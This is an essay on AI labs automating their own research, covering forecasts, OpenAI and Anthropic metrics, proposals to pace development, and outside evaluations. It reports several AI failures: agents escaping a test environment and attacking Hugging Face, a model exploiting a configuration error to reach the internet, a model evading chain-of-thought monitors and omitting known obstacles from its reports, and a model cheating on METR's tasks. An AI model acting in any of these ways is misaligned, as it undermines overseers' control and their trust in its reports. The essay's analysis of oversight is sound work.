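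In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared each of its measurable predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They calculated that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. They considered most of the qualitative predictions on pace. They had clearly overestimated the gap between companies, imagining OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and they now put the lead among the top American companies at two months or less.

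The headline number depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, where the scenario had done better. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they thought computing power was less central than what AI could do with it. That choice made their forecast look worse, which is some evidence that they graded in good faith.

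If events moved at 65% of the story's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Their personal forecasts were later still, with Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

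Those later dates caused some confusion about what the authors had believed all along. Eli Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, 2027 was only the most likely year, and the authors' medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. They added a prominent note about this in November 2025, and in January AI Futures Project published another post to correct misunderstandings. A title with a year in it was bound to mislead people who read little else, and critics can fairly say it sounded more urgent than the authors' own medians.

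Still, the dates let other people measure the error. AI 2027 overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 by about 50%, which nobody could have calculated from a warning of danger "soon". Kokotajlo argues that written forecasts help to separate people who understand the field from people who only think they do, and he expected plenty of criticism in 2027 for his mistakes. The team also took bets. Diego Basch staked $100 that no AI would reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with an outside judge to decide. When the team found a mistake in how it had drawn one of its graphs, it replaced the graph and said so on the page. A reader who thinks the team overestimates the pace of progress can now discount its next forecast by a known amount, which is hard to do with warnings that give no dates.

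A good grade for 2025 is some evidence that the authors read trends well, but very little evidence that a multiplier of 50 is possible. They wrote that their forecast through 2026 relied heavily on extending existing trends, and that the effects of AI on AI research only start to compound in 2027. They also graded themselves, and some of the qualitative predictions were easy. They admitted that one long passage, on how companies train their models, was already true when they published it.

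The multiplier has been the hardest thing to grade. After the scenario came out, the evaluation organisation METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In a comment on the grading, AI Futures Project (2026) conceded that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Its estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. It thought the speed-up had grown significantly during 2025 but remained very unsure how large it was.

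## OpenAI's dated targets for a research intern and an automated researcher

The AI Futures Project had to estimate from outside how much AI was speeding up research at the leading companies. OpenAI has since published its own figures, and it cited them in September 2026 when it announced that it had met the first of two public targets. Altman set both targets in October 2025, but the goal behind them began two years earlier as a safety plan.

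### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team to align superintelligence, which means making AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they had no way to control such a system. Existing methods depend on people judging what an AI does, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it work out how to align superintelligence.

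The automated researcher would have to be trustworthy before anyone could rely on its findings. Sutskever and Leike hoped to ensure this by having AI help people check difficult work and by automating the search for bad behaviour. They also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment. They gave themselves four years and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

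According to a footnote in the plan, solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that OpenAI had solved it, so outsiders would help judge whether it had succeeded. Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

By October 2025 the goal had become an automated *AI* researcher, which is quite different from an automated alignment researcher. An alignment researcher would help safety catch up with capabilities, while a general AI researcher would speed up both, and Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up capabilities more. OpenAI replied in its September 2026 post that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the system's time would go to safety.

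### Two dates and an admission

Altman announced the dates on 28 October 2025, in a livestream with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Chen, he called the September 2026 goal "plausible" that day. He was more definite in a post the next day, which Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. He wrote that OpenAI had "set internal goals" of an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added that "we may totally fail at this goal", but said OpenAI thought it was in the public interest to be transparent because of the extraordinary potential impacts.

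Pachocki said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). A reporter at The Information was struck by how specific his dates were, and described AI that can do research to improve itself as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. This supports part of the redundancy claim, because people in the industry already had the idea and only the dates were new. But the dates may have mattered a good deal to OpenAI's rivals, if those rivals are like the players in Conitzer's game who do best by matching each other.

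Nine days after the livestream, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. If so, many voters could still learn something new from an outside warning, even when rival companies would not.

OpenAI was vague about what would count as meeting the second target. On the livestream, Altman called it a "legitimate AI researcher" (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean an AI that handles entire research projects on its own. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, later described a system that also sets its own research questions, which is harder. When asked on the livestream when AGI would arrive, Altman said the term had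 become overloaded and that OpenAI's goal was to have the researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means" (quoted in full in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, 2025).

Unlike AI 2027, Altman's post gave dates without describing the milestones, so an outsider would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had missed one.

OpenAI probably had reasons besides the public interest for announcing the dates. On the day of the livestream, it completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, and it presented plans for $1.4 trillion of computing power alongside the targets. A date for an automated researcher helps OpenAI explain to investors what the computing power is for. Still, Altman could have kept the goals internal, and by publishing them he made it possible for critics to hold him to them.

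### Declaring the intern goal met

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had built the intern. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition has no requirement about GPUs, although Altman's original goal mentioned hundreds of thousands of them.

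Gear Live pointed out in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded themselves, but anyone could look up their predictions and score them differently. OpenAI's 2023 standard of convincing the research community would have been a much better check than its own measurements.

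The figures OpenAI published also fit the definition poorly. Its agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, and the company estimates a task's difficulty by how long a person would need. In the six months before the post, over half of the *successful* tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. In its November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 35% of tasks in this range on their own in October, up from 13% in March, so they still failed or needed help about two times in three. The definition also includes tasks that take a few days, on which agents would probably do worse.

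The claim could still be true, since human interns need supervision too and "under human direction" allows plenty of it. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, the company's latest model at the time, over a human research intern. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also works with the model. The claim is believable on a literal reading of the definition, though many people who hear "automated research intern" will imagine something that can work unsupervised for longer.

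The success rates themselves have problems. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which may be common in research. Researchers also gave the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, so the rise from 13% to 35% could understate the improvement.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays measures

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, the figure that drew the most attention. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so four agents running in parallel for two hours also make one. The time counts equally whether the work leads to a discovery or a dead end.

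The figure therefore measures running time, not research output. Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, misread it in his first sentence, where he wrote that the agents were producing more than three days of research *output* for every day that human researchers worked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned that the number may sound like three additional researchers. If an experienced journalist can misread the figure, outsiders who read these reports closely and explain them provide some value, even when every number comes from the company.

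An average of 3.1 also hides large differences between people. In mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 of inference (running the models) a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. OpenAI calculated both figures from the prices it charges outside customers, so they don't show what the agents cost the company. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

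OpenAI has some evidence closer to output. Experiments per person running them reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had also grown, which would produce more experiments with or without agents. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI concluded that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. Newman made the same objection to AI 2027's largest multipliers, and OpenAI now largely accepts that it applies to its own research.

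By November the use of agents had grown enormously. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily usage at $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, so it had quadrupled in about two months. At the 90th percentile it reached $23,000. Researchers may simply have been giving agents more work, though a move to more expensive models would have raised the figures too. The November report also broke down how often agents finished different kinds of task without help:

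| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The agents did best at watching and explaining, and worst at building the systems that a new model depends on. It is unrealistic to expect to hand them the whole process while the rates at the bottom of the table are this low.

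The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) covers parts of the November report that bear more directly on research progress. OpenAI asked staff who had the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than Codex at judging which ideas deserved attention but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

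A separate survey asked 101 people in the research organisation how much they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% for their team's headcount and 30% for computing power.

The same article compares two estimates of how fast frontier AI models are improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, they had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimated 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, while the agents' running time per researcher had risen elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays a day. The comparison is rough, because the two versions of the index may differ and a model released in the autumn reflects research from months before. Even so, the large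 increase in agent labour had not yet produced anything close to a proportional increase in the pace of progress, so the running times alone are far more alarming, or exciting, than the rest of the evidence justifies.

### The company's own warnings

The September post also contained warnings that an outside critic could have written. OpenAI said it didn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and that it couldn't assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities. It also renewed its call for mandatory public tracking of RSI.

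OpenAI said it was publishing this to support an informed public debate, but it never spelled out what RSI stood for. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed the omission and joked that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI". A voter or legislator who didn't know the term would have needed someone else to explain the most important part of the post.

Pachocki published a much more personal warning, *An Alien Mind* (2026), on the same day. He says that, based on internal results, he strongly expects that progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement" (RSI). He calls for "extreme caution" and worries that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He also says OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics in particular, but gives this lower priority because it considers RSI and automated alignment research urgent. This choice is stronger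 evidence than a target date would be for the redundancy claim's premise about plans and spending.

Pachocki's most specific worry is about monitoring the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out on the way to an answer. OpenAI reads these steps for signs of bad intentions, and tries not to reward or punish what the model writes there, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide anything. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. The models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. An outsider might have suspected this, but would have struggled to establish it for OpenAI's unreleased models.

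Despite these concerns, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, sees a case for training much smarter models quickly. The best argument, in his view, is that the world will need them to defend itself against other AI. Kahn finds this reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular, since a defender might need a capable model to protect a power grid from an attacker who has one. But the argument gives every developer a reason to hurry, and Pachocki himself warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

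Pachocki gives a second reason that fits Conitzer's game better. OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term. A company in that position can't solve the problem alone, so he asks for safety standards that bind every developer, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Until those exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

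OpenAI's chief scientist has said that RSI is close and dangerous, and he has internal results to point to, so it is hard to argue that an outsider does harm merely by saying the same. His essay even includes the competitive claim that Karnofsky feared, that a company must pursue RSI to keep up. An outsider can omit or dispute that claim much more easily than someone whose employer acts on it.

### The pauses and the March 2028 date

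OpenAI slowed its training twice in 2026. In July a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said that by September its researchers' documented effort on safety and alignment had risen by 77% since January.

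On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict where staff could run it. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease, so total use barely changed. This implies that the other models had nearly three times as many GPUs to begin with. OpenAI concluded that when new controls block one use of computing power, researchers will find another. A pause on one model may therefore do little to delay an automated researcher, and anyone asking for a slowdown would also have to ask how the chips will be used during it.

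The second pause came in September, two weeks after the intern announcement. A research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access, and that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

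Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, less than 3% of the 29 months between the livestream and March 2028. They didn't stop all research, and although OpenAI may have lost more time by working under tighter restrictions afterwards, the pauses alone are a weak reason to expect it to miss the target. As of late November 2026, OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the date.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

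OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical" in its safety framework, and said it was the first High-rated model it had released to the public. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives OpenAI credit for admitting this. Ten weeks earlier, in September, OpenAI had declared the intern goal met, days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it hadn't rated High. Either the intern was an unreleased system, or a model can qualify as a research intern without reaching High, the company's own warning level for self-improvement.

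The safety report also supports Pachocki's concern about monitoring. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also more likely to omit obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. Such omissions are a serious fault in a research assistant, because a researcher who relies on the report won't know what to check. The fault becomes more serious as OpenAI gives its agents longer tasks with less supervision.

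## Anthropic's 2026 reports on AI that builds AI

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models, has published no target date for an automated researcher. It has released figures on how much of its own work Claude does, along with warnings about where the trend leads. The first large set of these figures appeared on 4 June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark. Karnofsky, who had worried about warnings that misfire, was among those who gave feedback on it.

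### Code, self-estimates and a speed test

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude writes and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

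A company could have AI write all its code and still work no faster, so Anthropic also counted lines of code per person. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. They are also inconsistent about the baseline, since their introduction gives the same eightfold increase relative to 2021–2025, although output per engineer had already started to rise in 2025.

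Some of the extra code is for work that can be valuable but that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. But nobody had thought it worth that much time, so counting it as four years of progress would be misleading.

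In March Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that spring, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed it. A larger sample doesn't solve the basic problem that people have to guess how their month would have gone without tools they use all day.

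Anthropic also has a more controlled measure of one narrow skill. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that 52 times isn't a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because both models were given the same test.

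Claude has also done more open-ended research. In April, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves.

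This is close to what OpenAI wanted from an automated alignment researcher in its 2023 plan. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Much alignment research has no such score, and deciding what to measure is a large part of the work.

### Choosing the next step

According to Anthropic, the main gap between Claude and a system that could design its own successor is judgement about what to work on. *AI 2027* called much the same skill "research taste", and in its scenario AI acquired it within months of automating coding.

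Anthropic tested whether Claude models could choose better next steps than human researchers, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. It judged the model's choice better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

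The human had chosen badly in all of these moments, so even a mediocre adviser should win fairly often. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this and report in a footnote that Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong. The models won only about 20% of the time in that test.

A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose that every decision resembles one group or the other, and that the best model beats the human in 64% of decisions where the human went astray and 20% of the rest. It would then win half the time overall only if the human went astray in about 68% of decisions. Researchers at a leading AI company presumably go astray less often than that, so Claude was probably still worse than they were at choosing the next step.

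The second test checked whether the judge, itself a Claude model, favoured Claude. It rules out a constant preference for Claude but not a milder one. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all faced the same 129 moments, though a sample that size gives each percentage a margin of error of about eight points. Claude's judgement probably improved over those five months, but it is hard to know by how much.

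Favaro and Clark argue that AI research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good judgement. They write that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that researchers who no longer do this work themselves can direct much more of it. They also accept that Amdahl's law applies, so the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace. For example, Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

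The company's later figures suggest that human attention is becoming scarce more generally, even though researchers with good judgement may be able to direct more work than before. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic worked more hours than people for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, but agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

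### Three futures and a conditional pause

Favaro and Clark describe three ways AI development could go. In the first, progress stalls because scaling stops producing gains or because chips and electricity run short. They consider this unlikely, since nothing they can measure has levelled off yet. In the second, AI does most of AI development while people set the direction and judge the results, so a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. They think the evidence points to this second scenario.

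Their third possibility is full recursive self-improvement, running as fast as computing power allows. They are least sure what would happen to alignment in that case. Very capable models might find solutions people have missed, or might be wise enough to stop. But the occasional misalignment in today's models could also compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

They attach no dates to these futures, but Clark had done so a month earlier. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026), he put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is less demanding, since it allows some human direction. Clark's figures are a forecast, not a company goal, but a rival estimating how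 much time is left may not care about the difference.

Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They expect that Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had stopped. The systems for verifying this don't exist yet, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Several companies in several countries would also have to agree on what triggers a pause and what ends it. Favaro and Clark argue that a pause by one company alone would mainly change which company leads.

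This is the strategy of a player in the version of Conitzer's game where a player does best by matching the rival. Anthropic would hold off if the other developers did, and keeps going because they are going ahead. Favaro and Clark also accurately describe the problem that a developer who continued while the others paused "could inherit the lead", which is the part Karnofsky's friend would remember.

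Several news reports presented the condition as a demand. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", and Tom's Hardware wrote that it was saying "we might need to hit the pause button on AI altogether". Scientific American more accurately wrote that companies should be ready to slow down, and quoted the sentence about having the option. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described a call for a verifiable global mechanism and noted how carefully Anthropic had framed it. The difference matters to anyone outside the companies who wants a pause, because readers of the less accurate reports might think a leading developer had already asked for one.

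### The share of research that Claude leads

On 17 September Anthropic introduced a measure of automation itself, the R&D Automation Index, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI:

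| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3 | Large portions of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no human in the loop |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. At AL4 a person still sets the task, but the word "leads" is easy to misread as meaning that Claude decides what to study. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, used the word "drives", which could give the same impression.

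Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The line between doing large portions of a task under close direction and doing most of it under supervision is blurry, so a rater that drew it slightly differently could move a lot of work from one level to the other. A consistent bias would affect each percentage more than the trend. Bias alone would be unlikely to produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless staff had also started describing their work differently.

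Anthropic also published figures on supervision, which outsiders had no other way to get. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. Another system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a human. Anthropic's staff therefore rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their agents. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work.

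The index measures who does the work. Anthropic estimated how much faster the work was going that month in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it publishes with a model. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but did not claim a doubling. AI now led a quarter of the work and took part in nearly all of it, but Anthropic's minimum estimate of the overall effect was much smaller than the fourfold gain its staff had reported. In early November METR, which had access to internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year before.

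Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that estimate, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

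In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic treats the details of its methods as a data hazard, but it publishes the idea that AI speeds up AI research, along with a rough estimate of the effect. This supports the redundancy claim, because an outsider who repeats the idea reveals nothing that Anthropic wants to hide and usually has no better number to offer. McCandlish has an obvious commercial motive for secrecy, but he would have had the same motive to hide the overall speed-up, which METR was free to publish.

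### Pacing the frontier

By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted more than an option to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on the 12th. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

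He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He said he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

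Altman and Musk backed Amodei, but the governments that would have to act did not. Ghaffary reports that Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. That reading has some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

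On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

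A mandatory wait would rule out the most extreme case in Ord's mathematics, infinite capability at a finite date, because each generation of models would take at least as long as the wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows about four to six generations a year, while 14 days allows up to 26. Progress could still be dangerously fast if each generation were much better than the last, so the wait helps mainly by giving people time to study a model before it helps develop the next one.

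Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This is in tension with the June report, which called the option of a temporary pause good for the world. Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further and answered the essay by promoting a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence encourages other companies to race too. Those companies haven't obviously slowed down. Google, for example, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

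### The charge of marketing

Each of these warnings came at a convenient time for Anthropic. In June the company was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had confidentially filed a draft prospectus by the time Amodei published his first essay, and his second appeared less than two weeks after the shares began trading. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes an unresolved tension between warning the public about a technology and asking investors to fund more of it.

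Critics make two accusations that need different answers. One is that Anthropic exaggerates the danger because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Tom's Hardware wondered about "bluster from Claude HQ", and Quartz thought an essay Amodei published in January also read as "a positioning statement". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the September essay, but sets it aside because he thinks he can find weaknesses in Amodei's argument without questioning Amodei's sincerity.

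The other accusation is that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says such rules would let incumbents write the law and "close the club behind them". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from Le Pogam's verdict on the plan. He also complains that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

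Some defenders answer the accusation of hype by vouching for Amodei's character. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha sees someone who feels a genuine obligation to describe what he expects. Anthropic's numbers are a better defense, because they don't look like advertising. Favaro and Clark called their most striking figure an overstatement and published the test in which Claude lost to good human decisions four times out of five. Anthropic's September estimate of its own speed-up was also no higher than METR's estimate six weeks later. METR had to rely on the company's data, but a company trying to exaggerate its acceleration would hardly have published a lower figure than its outside reviewers did.

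Amodei can also point to the delay, which he calls "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A warning is more believable when the speaker gives something up to make it, but it isn't clear how much Anthropic gave up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else, but it makes the delay less convincing as a sacrifice.

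None of this answers Le Pogam's objection, because accurate figures about acceleration don't settle who should write the rules. The objection is weakest for a small company far from the frontier, which a waiting period for frontier models wouldn't affect. It is stronger for a challenger about to catch up, which would have to meet requirements that Anthropic helped to design and had already been practising. Le Pogam has a commercial interest too, but so far Amodei has written much more about how to check the companies than the regulator.

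## Outside checks on the developers' claims

Amodei wants outsiders to check what AI companies, including his own, report about themselves. Several groups had begun doing so before he asked. Their findings support some of the companies' claims about automated research and undermine others.

### A test the model cheated on

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. A research project can take a person weeks, so a model with a horizon of a few hours is unlikely to finish one alone. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI launched that summer (METR, 2026).

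The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and the result depended heavily on that decision:

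| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure |

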